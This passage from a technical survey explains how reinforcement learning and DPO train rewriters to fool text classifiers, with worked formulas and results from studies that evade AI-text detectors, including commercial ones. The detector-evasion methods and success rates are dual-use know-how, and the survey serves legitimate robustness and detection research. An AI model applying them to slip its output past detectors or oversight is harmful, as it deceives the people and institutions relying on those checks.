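Roth and colleagues use this method, with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward. Their rewriter is a paraphrase model built on T5, a language model that reads a whole input text and then generates an output text. The training sets contain only 2,972 film-review sentences and 1,370 fragments of financial news. The rewriter rewrites each text once per pass over the data, for up to 100 passes on the reviews and 200 on the news. A run took about 4 to 64 hours on a single graphics card.

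Each source has its own baseline, which is the average reward of 48 rewrites generated in the latest validation phase. The baseline is high for sentences that are easy to attack and low for hard ones. Updating the baselines for the film reviews takes about 143,000 rewrites, while a training pass uses 2,972, so nearly all the rewrites are generated only to estimate the expected reward.

The table gives the attack success rates before and after training for the runs trained at the higher of two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the sampled rewrites more varied. Each row is a different way of generating the 48 test rewrites. Beam search builds up the texts to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the two "diverse" versions force those texts to differ from one another.

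| Generation method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | Financial news, before | Financial news, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 30.6% | 46.8% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 85.5% | 11.3% | 88.1% |
| Beam search, slightly diverse | 20.6% | 57.7% | 13.2% | 79.9% |
| Beam search, highly diverse | 24.5% | 37.3% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Beam search was the worst method before training and the best afterwards. This makes sense because an ordinary paraphraser's most probable outputs are cautious rewordings, while training moves probability onto rewrites that fool the classifier.

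The rewriter's 85.5% for film reviews compares with 67.7% for TextFooler at a similar number of queries, but the comparison favors the rewriter in two ways. The rewriter succeeds if just one of its 48 rewrites works, and on average 19.6 of them (about 41%) did. Each of its figures also comes from the best of three runs with different random seeds, chosen on validation data, and Roth and colleagues report large differences between seeds.

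The paper also gives inconsistent figures for beam search, with 85.5% and 88.1% in its tables but 61.9% and 82.0% in one passage of the text. At 61.9%, the rewriter would have done worse than TextFooler on film reviews. The higher figures are probably right, since two tables agree on them and 85.5% appears elsewhere in the text.

A third experiment used the average over three seeds instead of the best seed. On a classifier that sorts questions into six types, the trained paraphraser averaged 95.8%, compared with 42.2% for the untrained paraphraser and 91.2% for a search that needed 150 queries. This is better evidence that the training works, although the experiment still allowed 48 attempts per question.

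### PPO's clipped ratio

REINFORCE uses each batch of rewrites for one update and then discards it. Generating a batch is slow because language models produce text one token at a time, so making several updates from the same batch would be useful. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this with the ordinary policy gradient often ruins the policy by changing it too much. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy, and nothing limits how far later updates shift the probabilities of the same few outputs.

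Their method, PPO, keeps track of how much each token's probability has changed since the old policy produced the batch:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and exceeds 1 for a token that has become more probable. PPO then maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

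where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is usually about 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. The table works through three cases with advantages of 1.34 and −1.34.

| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped ratio × advantage | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.5 | 2.01 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| −1.34 | 0.5 | −0.67 | −1.07 | −1.07 |
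| −1.34 | 1.5 | −2.01 | −1.61 | −2.01 |

Clipping stops a token from contributing to the gradient only when its probability has already changed a lot in the desired direction. In the first case, a good token has become 1.5 times as probable, but PPO counts it as 1.2, so making it still more probable would not raise the objective. In the second, a bad token has already become much less probable, so it also stops contributing. In the third, a bad token has become more probable, perhaps as a side effect of changes elsewhere. The minimum is the unclipped value here, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back down.

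Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other limit, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average of 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty in place of clipping reached 0.74. Those policies were tiny networks controlling robot joints, so the exact scores are little guide to results on text, but researchers adopted the clipped form for training language models.

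The clip is a weaker limit than it may appear. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as removing the incentive to leave the range, which approximates a strict limit with much less computation. The clip also applies to each token separately, so if all 100 tokens of a rewrite become 1.2 times as probable, the whole rewrite becomes about 80 million times as probable.

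### The value network and the KL penalty

PPO usually gets its advantages from a second model, the value network, also called the critic. It reads the source and the part of the rewrite generated so far, and predicts the total reward still to come. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions alongside the updates to the policy. The prediction $V_t$ before a token and the prediction $V_{t+1}$ after it give

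$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

where $r_t$ is any reward given at that token and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, often set to 1 or close to it. The advantage is a weighted sum of $\delta_t$ and the same quantity for the tokens that follow. If the prediction is 0.5 before the rewriter writes "disappointing" and 0.3 after it, that word gets a $\delta_t$ of −0.2, even if the finished rewrite does well. A good value network can thus tell which words helped, whereas REINFORCE gives every token in a rewrite the same credit.

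Language-model versions of PPO also subtract a KL penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a model to solve mathematical problems, writes the usual form as

$$r_t=r_\varphi(x,y_{\le t})-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward from the scoring model, normally zero until the last token. If the rewriter gives a token a probability of 0.3, the reference model gives it 0.1 and beta is 0.2, the token costs 0.22.

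Clipping keeps each step small by comparing the policy with its own version from the start of the current batch. Many small steps in one direction can still take the rewriter far from ordinary paraphrasing, so the KL penalty penalizes the policy's total distance from the frozen reference model throughout training.

### PPO on FLAN-T5

*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (Kassem and Saad, 2024) uses PPO to train a rewriter called TPRL, short for "targeted paraphrasing via RL". Kassem and Saad start from FLAN-T5-large, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and fine-tune it to paraphrase first. They collect 560,550 paraphrase pairs and keep 96,073, dropping pairs whose sentences share more than half their words or have the shared words in much the same order. The rewriter therefore already makes substantial changes to a sentence before training against a classifier begins.

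The second stage trains the rewriter against a classifier for thirty passes, with a KL coefficient of 0.2. Half of the reward is for lowering the classifier's confidence in the true label, and half is for the source and rewrite entailing each other. Kassem and Saad trained separate rewriters against five classifiers, on tasks such as sentiment analysis and offensive language detection.

The rewriter is trained with a variant of PPO called natural language policy optimisation. At each position, a language model chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would produce nonsense. The variant masks all but the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%, and updates the mask from time to time during training. As a result, the rewriter wastes fewer samples on gibberish and is less likely to find a strange string that happens to score well.

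Kassem and Saad also generate ten versions of each rewrite, use a separate tool to pick the most fluent and adequate one, and send only that one to the reward function. This keeps the training examples readable, but it also makes the scored rewrites better than the rewriter's typical output. PPO's formula assumes they are ordinary samples from the policy, so the updates only approximate the intended gradient.

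The reward changed the rewriter's behaviour. A BERT classifier correctly labelled 64.4% of the paraphraser's texts before this second stage of training and 34.8% afterwards. The comparison is rough because on some tasks too few of the plain paraphraser's rewrites passed the quality filter, so the two averages probably don't cover the same tasks.

### GRPO's group average

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which drops the value network. The policy generates a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, and the group's own average reward serves as the baseline:

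$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose four rewrites of one source receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.224 gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token in a rewrite gets that rewrite's advantage. For each token in the best rewrite, PPO's clipped objective multiplies 1.34 by the token's probability ratio, but counts a ratio of 1.5 as 1.2.

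Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the rewards' scale, so rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In GRPO the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective and isn't divided this way, so its weight relative to the advantages also stays the same. In Roth and colleagues' design, larger rewards reduce the relative weight of the KL penalty.

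The same division has a drawback, because rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 also produce advantages from −1.34 to 1.34. A group whose rewards hardly differ therefore changes the weights as much as one whose best rewrite is far ahead, even if the differences are only noise in the classifier's score. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewriter learns nothing from that source.

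Equal rewards are most common when each reward can only be 0 or 1, as with a classifier that returns only a label. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards for correct answers to problems. If one of eight rewrites flips the label, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If none does, the standard deviation is zero, and a small constant added to it prevents division by zero.

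GRPO also estimates the KL divergence differently. For each token it computes

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is never negative. For the token with a probability of 0.3 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference model, this is 0.43, while the plain log ratio is 1.10. With the two probabilities swapped, it is 0.90, while the plain log ratio is −1.10 and would count as a bonus. Both have the same average over samples from the policy.

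In practice, GRPO can come very close to REINFORCE. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question and made only one update per batch. The current and old policies are therefore identical when the update is computed, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The method is then REINFORCE with a group average as the baseline, a rescaled reward and a KL penalty.

### Two rewriters trained with GRPO

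David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, trained six rewriters to disguise AI-written text, each against a different detector. Four of the detectors were commercial services whose scores served directly as the reward. Each rewriter started as Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, and was trained on AI-written versions of 10,000 scientific abstracts. Training each rewriter took 714 steps and two hours on eight high-end graphics cards.

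Their printed formula is even closer to REINFORCE than the *DeepSeekMath* version is. It subtracts the group average from the reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it has no ratio or clipping. The reward contains no similarity term, and the KL coefficient is only 0.001. Because this penalty is so weak, preserving the meaning must depend mostly on the instruction to paraphrase and the starting model's tendencies.

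David and Gervais also trained a version of the model on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example outputs without a detector. Against one commercial detector, the supervised version's rewrites passed as human 18% of the time, compared with 94% for the version trained on that detector's score. Selection at test time contributed to the 94%, since the rewriter generates eight candidates for each passage and keeps the one with the lowest detector score.

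*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, February 2026) starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trains it against two detectors at once. One is a trained classifier, and the other, Fast-DetectGPT, checks for statistical traces of a language model's word choices. The paper excludes two slower detectors from the reward and uses them for testing. Training runs for 1,875 updates, each using 16 source texts and eight rewrites per text.

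The training uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This greatly reduces the resources needed for reinforcement learning on a model of this size, since only the added matrices need gradients. It can also save memory, because the frozen weights without the added matrices can serve as the reference model, so no separate copy is needed.

| Study | Rewriter | Method | Expected reward comes from | Rewrites per source per training step | KL coefficient |
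|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | T5 paraphraser | REINFORCE | Average of 48 earlier rewrites | 1 | 0.4 |
| Kassem and Saad | FLAN-T5-large | PPO variant | Value network | 1, chosen from 10 | 0.2 |
| David and Gervais | Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | Group average | Several | 0.001 |
| Ranganath and Ramesh | Qwen3-4B | GRPO | Group average | 8 | 0.05 |

The KL coefficients don't rank the studies by strictness, partly because the penalties enter the training in different ways.

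### Why recent work uses GRPO

Memory is the main reason. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that PPO's value network is often as large as the policy. At two bytes per weight, a second four-billion-parameter model takes 8 gigabytes for its weights alone, and training it takes several times more. The classifier and similarity models need memory too.

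The value network is also hard to train. *DeepSeekMath* points out that normally only the last token receives a reward, yet the network must predict accurately at every token. This may be especially hard for a rewriter, because a classifier's output can depend on a phrase that comes late in the text. A poor value network gives misleading advantages, while a group average needs no training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models from preferences, explains that GRPO usually needs many more outputs per input than PPO, because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. For a rewriter, that means more queries to the classifier, which raises the cost if the classifier is a paid service. However, GRPO uses all eight of Ranganath and Ramesh's rewrites for both the baseline and the gradient, whereas Roth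 and colleagues use their 48 baseline rewrites only for the baseline.

David and Gervais add that GRPO is more stable, learns faster from several rewrites at once, and adapts better as detectors change. The last point is doubtful, because a finished rewriter doesn't change when a detector does, and they acknowledge that the cost of retraining may make it hard to keep up. Like Ranganath and Ramesh, they give reasons for their design choice but no results from PPO on the same task.

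The case for GRPO is therefore mostly that it uses fewer computing resources, and LoRA weakens that case somewhat. Schulman and colleagues allowed for the policy and value networks to share most of their parameters, and with LoRA, a value network built on the same frozen weights as the rewriter would need little extra memory. The value network might also identify which words in a rewrite fooled the classifier, which a group average can't do.

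### Learning which words to replace

Reinforcement learning can also adapt an attack to a classifier without training a model to write whole texts. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents XARELLO, which edits one token at a time. For every token in the text, the language model BERT proposes 20 replacements. A network then predicts how much reward each edit will eventually bring, and XARELLO makes the edit with the highest predicted reward.

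This is Q-learning, where Q stands for the predicted value of an action. It isn't a policy-gradient method, because the network predicts rewards instead of assigning probabilities to texts. After each edit, the training program compares the prediction with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next edit, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The method works because the network can score every possible edit, which would be impossible for every paraphrase of a sentence.

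XARELLO receives a reward after every edit, so its rewards come more often than a rewriter's. An edit that flips the label earns 1, and any other edit earns the amount by which it moved the classifier's score in the right direction. XARELLO learns during an adaptation phase of 20 passes over a training set, with five attempts at each text and up to five edits per attempt. Some of these edits are random, so that it finds replacements it would not otherwise have tried. The network is then frozen. When attacking a new text, XARELLO still queries the classifier after each edit, but it no longer learns from the results.

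Przybyła and colleagues tested it on classifiers that detect misinformation. On a fact-checking task with BERT as the target, it succeeded on 99.5% of texts with an average of 7.4 queries. Without adaptation, the same system succeeded on 86.2% with an average of 74 queries. BERT-ATTACK, a similar search that doesn't learn, succeeded on 77.0% with an average of 147. These averages exclude the adaptation phase, which allowed up to 25 queries on each of 3,200 texts in each pass, or up to 1.6 million queries over all passes.

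XARELLO did much worse than BERT-ATTACK on long texts. It succeeded on 58.3% of news articles, compared with 96.5% for BERT-ATTACK, and adaptation had raised its rate by only about two points. A 512-token article has 10,240 possible edits at each step, and five edits are rarely enough to change the classifier's decision, so XARELLO had few successes to learn from.

XARELLO's edits are also cruder than a paraphrase. It can't add or delete words, and it often replaces part of a word, as when it changed "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically".

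## How does DPO train the rewriter from classifier scores?

DPO has the same objective as the policy-gradient methods but learns from a fixed collection of preference pairs. Each pair holds two rewrites of the same source, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The trainer can generate and score all the rewrites before training starts, so training itself doesn't need the classifier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for learning from human judgements. For a rewriter, the classifier's scores replace those judgements.

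### From the objective to a loss

The derivation starts from a known formula for the policy that maximises the objective. For one source $x$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

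$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a rewriter can produce only two rewrites of a source. The reference model gives the cautious one a probability of 0.9 and the bold one 0.1, and their rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. The best policy picks the bold rewrite 69% of the time with a beta of 0.2, and more than 99.99% of the time with a beta of 0.05. The normaliser at the higher beta is about 7.9, but computing it for a real rewriter would mean summing a term for every text the model could write.

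DPO avoids that sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example with a beta of 0.2, the normaliser contributes 0.414 to each rewrite's reward. The log-ratio adds 0.386 for the bold rewrite, giving a reward of 0.8, and −0.214 for the cautious rewrite, giving 0.2.

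The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of how often a judge prefers one option to another. It sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, and the difference of 0.6 in the example gives 65%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and both rewrites have the same source, so the normaliser cancels. The difference between the two log-ratio terms, 0.386 − (−0.214), therefore equals the full reward difference of 0.6.

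Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and asking it to give the observed choices the highest possible probability, produces the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss uses only the probabilities that the rewriter and the reference model assign to existing texts. The rewriter's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, so ordinary gradient descent works without a value network or an estimate of the expected reward.

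### One loss, worked through

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has already made some progress on a pair. The chosen rewrite has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The rejected rewrite has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, so the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

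The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen rewrite and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of beta times $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The sigma factor is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.378 for the pair above. It would be 0.622 if the policy ranked the two rewrites in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.5. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

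The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, 0.474, as +2 and −3, even though the −1 means the chosen rewrite has become less probable than it was before training. This is one of the known ways DPO fails.

### A judge that never changes its mind

The Bradley–Terry model suits human judges, who sometimes disagree. If people preferred the bold rewrite 65% of the time, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of about 0.6, because a larger margin would raise the loss on the 35% of pairs labelled the other way by more than it lowered the loss on the rest. A classifier ranks the same two texts the same way every time, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even beyond a margin of 5, where it is already only 0.0067.

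The policy that DPO moves towards therefore differs slightly from the optimum of the original objective with the classifier's score as the reward. *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026) handles this in its analysis by multiplying the classifier's score by a constant large enough to make every preference nearly certain. Multiplying the reward by 100 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing beta by 100. In practice, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data determine where training stops.

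Beta sets how soon a pair stops contributing to training. With a beta of 5, a gap of 1 between the log-ratios gives a margin of 5, and the weight on that pair drops to 0.007. With a beta of 0.05, the same gap leaves the weight at 0.49, so the pair keeps changing the policy.

### The higher score wins

The simplest way to make a pair is to sample two texts and choose the one the classifier scores higher. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) did this with detectors of AI-written text. Their model, Llama-2-7B, continues a web page from its first eight tokens rather than rewriting a text. For each opening, they sampled two continuations and marked the one the detector scored as more human as chosen. They trained on up to 30,000 pairs, which required about 60,000 scored texts, a quarter as many as *StealthRL* used.

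For each detector, they trained models with three values of beta. Among the models whose perplexity rose by no more than 1 from the starting value of 8.7, they kept the one with the lowest AUROC. The table shows the results against the detector used in training.

| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large classifier | 0.84 | 0.63 | 9.0 |
| RoBERTa-base classifier | 0.78 | 0.53 | 8.9 |
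| Log-probability | 0.69 | 0.32 | 9.0 |
| Log-rank | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.7 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 | 9.5 |
| DetectLLM | 0.82 | 0.61 | 9.5 |

The last four detectors are statistical tests that, like Fast-DetectGPT, need no training examples. Results varied more on commercial detectors, falling from 0.99 to 0.62 on one but only from 0.75 to 0.74 on another.

In the main result, less than a day of DPO training lowered the RoBERTa-large classifier's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.63, which is still better than chance. This 2024 result showed that training on a few tens of thousands of comparisons could achieve much of what a reinforcement-learning loop does. With a looser limit on perplexity, the AUROC fell to 0.30, below chance. The perplexity figures measure how well the model predicts ordinary web pages, so they show that it had forgotten little about language in general, but they don't measure how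 fluent its own output is.

A single score is enough to rank continuations because they have no source text to stay faithful to. Ranking rewrites by the classifier's score alone would reward losing content. In the invented example from the discussion of rewards, rewrite A lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.30 and had a similarity of 0.95 to the source, B lowered it by 0.60 with a similarity of 0.85, and C lowered it by 0.85 with a similarity of 0.40. C would win every pair it appeared in, despite being the least similar to the source.

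### Pairs that take account of meaning

*TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by filtering out most of the awkward pairs. Its rewriter, which disguises an author's style, starts from a small model trained to simplify text. That model produces two versions of each source. A privacy score measures how far the style has moved from the source, and a utility score measures how close the content has stayed. A pair enters the training set only if the privacy scores differ by more than 0.10 and the utility scores by less than 0.05. Loiseau and colleagues added this filter because training converged faster without pairs whose privacy scores were close. The version with the higher privacy score is the chosen one, and training runs for three passes with a beta of 0.1.

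The two rewrites in each remaining pair keep about the same amount of content, so the rewriter can't learn to drop content for a better score. But the filter also wastes data. It would discard all three pairs formed by A, B and C, which have similarity gaps of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.55, including the useful preference for B over C.

It also checks only the difference in utility between the two rewrites, not how high either one is. A pair with similarities of 0.40 and 0.42 passes as easily as a pair with 0.93 and 0.95, and DPO trains the rewriter to prefer whichever rewrite hides the author better, with no signal that both lost most of the text. Requiring a minimum utility for the chosen rewrite would fix this.

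PUPPET, the method in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (Saito, Koike and colleagues, 2026), samples five answers to each prompt and gives each a detector score and a quality score. Like DEPO, it rescales the two kinds of score separately within the group, then averages each answer's two scores. It uses the answer with the highest average as the chosen answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer.

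PUPPET trains a model to be easier to detect, so that a company can recognise its own model's output. Training for evasion would only require reversing the sign of the detector score. The model writes answers, summaries and essays rather than rewriting text, but its preference pairs balance two goals, detector score and writing quality, as a rewriter's pairs must. On essays, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.993, and a language model's grade rose from 6.77 to 7.19 out of 9. Pairs based on the detector score alone raised AUROC slightly further but lowered writing quality, by up to 0.3 points on the essay scale.

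On question answering, AUROC reached 1.00 after only about 1,000 training examples. The saved scores can be reused, so changing the balance between the two goals only requires recombining them and training again. Evasion may be harder, since the detector could already recognise most of the model's output and PUPPET only had to strengthen existing traits.

A less obvious problem with combined scores is that the wrong rewrite can be rejected. Averaging the rescaled scores gives about −0.18 for A, 0.28 for B and −0.10 for C. B is correctly chosen, but A, the most faithful of the three, has the lowest average and is rejected. This pair trains the rewriter to give up similarity for evasion, and C, which lost most of the content, is left out of the training set.

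In *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization*, Liu and May (2024) trained a rewriter to change the style of a text. They multiplied a style classifier's score by scores for meaning and fluency, then paired the rewrite with the highest product against the one with the lowest. In some pairs, the preferred rewrite was worse than the rejected one on one of the three scores. When this happened often for a score, the quality it measured declined after training.

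They fix this by raising each score to a power before multiplying, and they set the powers by counting reversals. They increase the power on style until style has fewer reversals than either meaning or fluency. They then increase the power on meaning as far as they can while style still has the fewest, and do the same for fluency. In the invented example, multiplying the drop in confidence by the similarity gives 0.29, 0.51 and 0.34, which again pairs B with A. Squaring the similarity gives 0.27, 0.43 and 0.14, which pairs B with C. The new pair trains the rewriter to keep content and give up some evasion. One pair can't serve both goals here, so the balance has to come from the whole set of pairs, which the counting controls.

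### Human text as the chosen text

When the aim is to pass as human, the trainer can use human writing as the chosen text. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B write news articles and scientific abstracts from the titles of human-written ones. In each pair, the human original was the chosen text and the model's version was the rejected one. They did not use a detector to label the pairs, so the training taught human style in general rather than the weaknesses of one classifier.

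Training on about 7,000 pairs lowered the average F1 score of Binoculars on news written by Llama from 0.99 to 0.33. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of texts caught, and here it is averaged over the human and machine classes. A detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.33 on a balanced test set, so Binoculars had stopped separating human from machine text. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser that tried to fool it, fell less, from 0.94 to 0.79.

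Pedrotti and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs by style. They trained a simple classifier on linguistic features, took the ten most informative ones, and kept the pairs in which human and machine text differed most on them. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of machine texts that RADAR caught fell from 93% to 32% when the pairs were chosen this way, and to 62% when they were chosen at random. But random pairs did more to weaken the two detectors that the researchers had trained on the same kind of text.

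This set-up doesn't carry over directly to rewriting. Two articles written from the same title can report different facts, and a rewriter trained on such pairs would learn to change the content. The rewriter needs pairs in which the human text has the same content as the machine text, and these are rare.

Gu and colleagues build training pairs starting from human texts, because any language model can rewrite a human text in its own style, while turning machine text into human text is hard. They collect texts that the detector accepts as human, have a model polish each one, and keep the cases in which the detector flags the polished version. This yields about 6,000 pairs, each containing a machine-style source and a human original with nearly the same content.

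Their rewriter, a small model with about 0.1 billion parameters, then goes through three further stages:

1. Supervised training teaches it to turn the machine-style text back into the human original. A learned style setting tells it whether to write like a human or a machine, and half of the training loss is for reproducing the machine text unchanged, which helps it keep the content.
2. DPO uses the human original as the chosen text. The rejected text is the rewriter's own attempt, and the pair counts only if the detector still catches that attempt.
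3. At test time, GPT-5 polishes the rewrite sentence by sentence, and a change stays only if the detector still takes the text for human.

The DPO stage needs only the detector's label, not its score. The success rates below were measured against a RoBERTa classifier trained on each kind of text.

| Training | Essays | Reuters news | Fiction | Humanities | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
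| Style training only | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| DPO, both texts pass as human | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| DPO, detector catches the rejected text | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Style training accounts for much of the success everywhere except in news. DPO raises the average from 0.64 to 0.89 with the stricter pairs and to 0.77 with the looser ones. On humanities and social science, DPO with the looser pairs does slightly worse than no DPO.

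Gu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The first is convincing. If both texts pass as human, the difference between their detector scores means little, so labelling one as the winner adds noise. The second is that a caught text starts with a high implied reward, which gives the pair more weight in the gradient, but this doesn't hold at the start of training. The implied reward is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, which is zero for every text at that point, so all pairs start with the same weight.

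Across six kinds of text and five detectors, the full method had an average success rate of 92%. However, the polishing by GPT-5 repairs damage done earlier, so the final text quality is a poor measure of the trained rewriter alone. On essays, polishing raised BERTScore from 0.83 to 0.90 and an automatic rating of writing quality from 0.37 to 0.66. One of the two commercial detectors also caught only 34% to 54% of the machine texts before any rewriting. On Reuters news, it missed 64% of the originals and 59% of the rewrites, so the attack gained nothing there.

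The same study used a version of Nicks and colleagues' method to train a paraphraser with half a billion parameters. It fooled the RoBERTa classifier on at most 31% of texts, and on none in three of the six domains. Its writing quality score on essays was only 0.15, which suggests that training failed, so the comparison is weak evidence against ranking a model's own samples.

A better argument for starting with style training is that DPO may struggle to teach a style the reference model almost never produces. In the formula for the best policy, the reward multiplies the reference model's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a beta of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a rewrite with a reference probability of one in a billion could rise to at most about one in 45,000. Near-certain preferences loosen that limit, but a rewriter that never produces human-sounding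 text still has no successful rewrites of its own to learn from.

### What a pair leaves out

A preference pair records which rewrite did better but not by how much. A rewrite that lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.51 to 0.50 is marked as preferred in the same way as one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.05. GRPO keeps more of this information because the advantages within a group still reflect the relative gaps between rewards.

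*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to restore the lost information. ODPO subtracts from the margin an offset that grows with the difference in reward. With an offset of 0.5, the pair above would have a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.474, so training would push the probabilities of the two rewrites further apart. Other variants adjust beta to the size of the gap, or train on clear-cut pairs before close ones. Filters such as TAROT's are cruder because they drop the close pairs and treat the rest alike.

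Pairs also contain only rewrites that were sampled. If both rewrites of a source fail to fool the classifier, the one that came closer becomes the chosen text, and DPO trains the rewriter to imitate a failed rewrite. If the classifier returns only labels, such a source gives no pair. When one rewrite in twenty succeeds, two samples include both a success and a failure only 9.5% of the time, and eight samples do so about 34% of the time.

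Sampling more candidates and pairing the best with the worst helps, up to a point. When Saito and colleagues varied the number of candidates per essay prompt, AUROC rose from 0.940 with two candidates to 0.993 with five, but did not improve further with eight or eleven.

### Fresh pairs in repeated rounds

Sampling more candidates from the original model still only covers texts that model could write. As DPO changes the rewriter, it begins to produce texts unlike any in the training set, with new mistakes that no preference pair penalises. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe this mismatch as a main weakness of fixed preference data. The usual remedy is iterative or online DPO, which involves sampling new rewrites from the current rewriter, scoring them, building new pairs and training again.

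Liu and May train their style rewriter with DPO in rounds. After each round, the trained model generates the next set of rewrites and becomes the new reference model. They report that it outperforms earlier style-transfer systems on both of their datasets.

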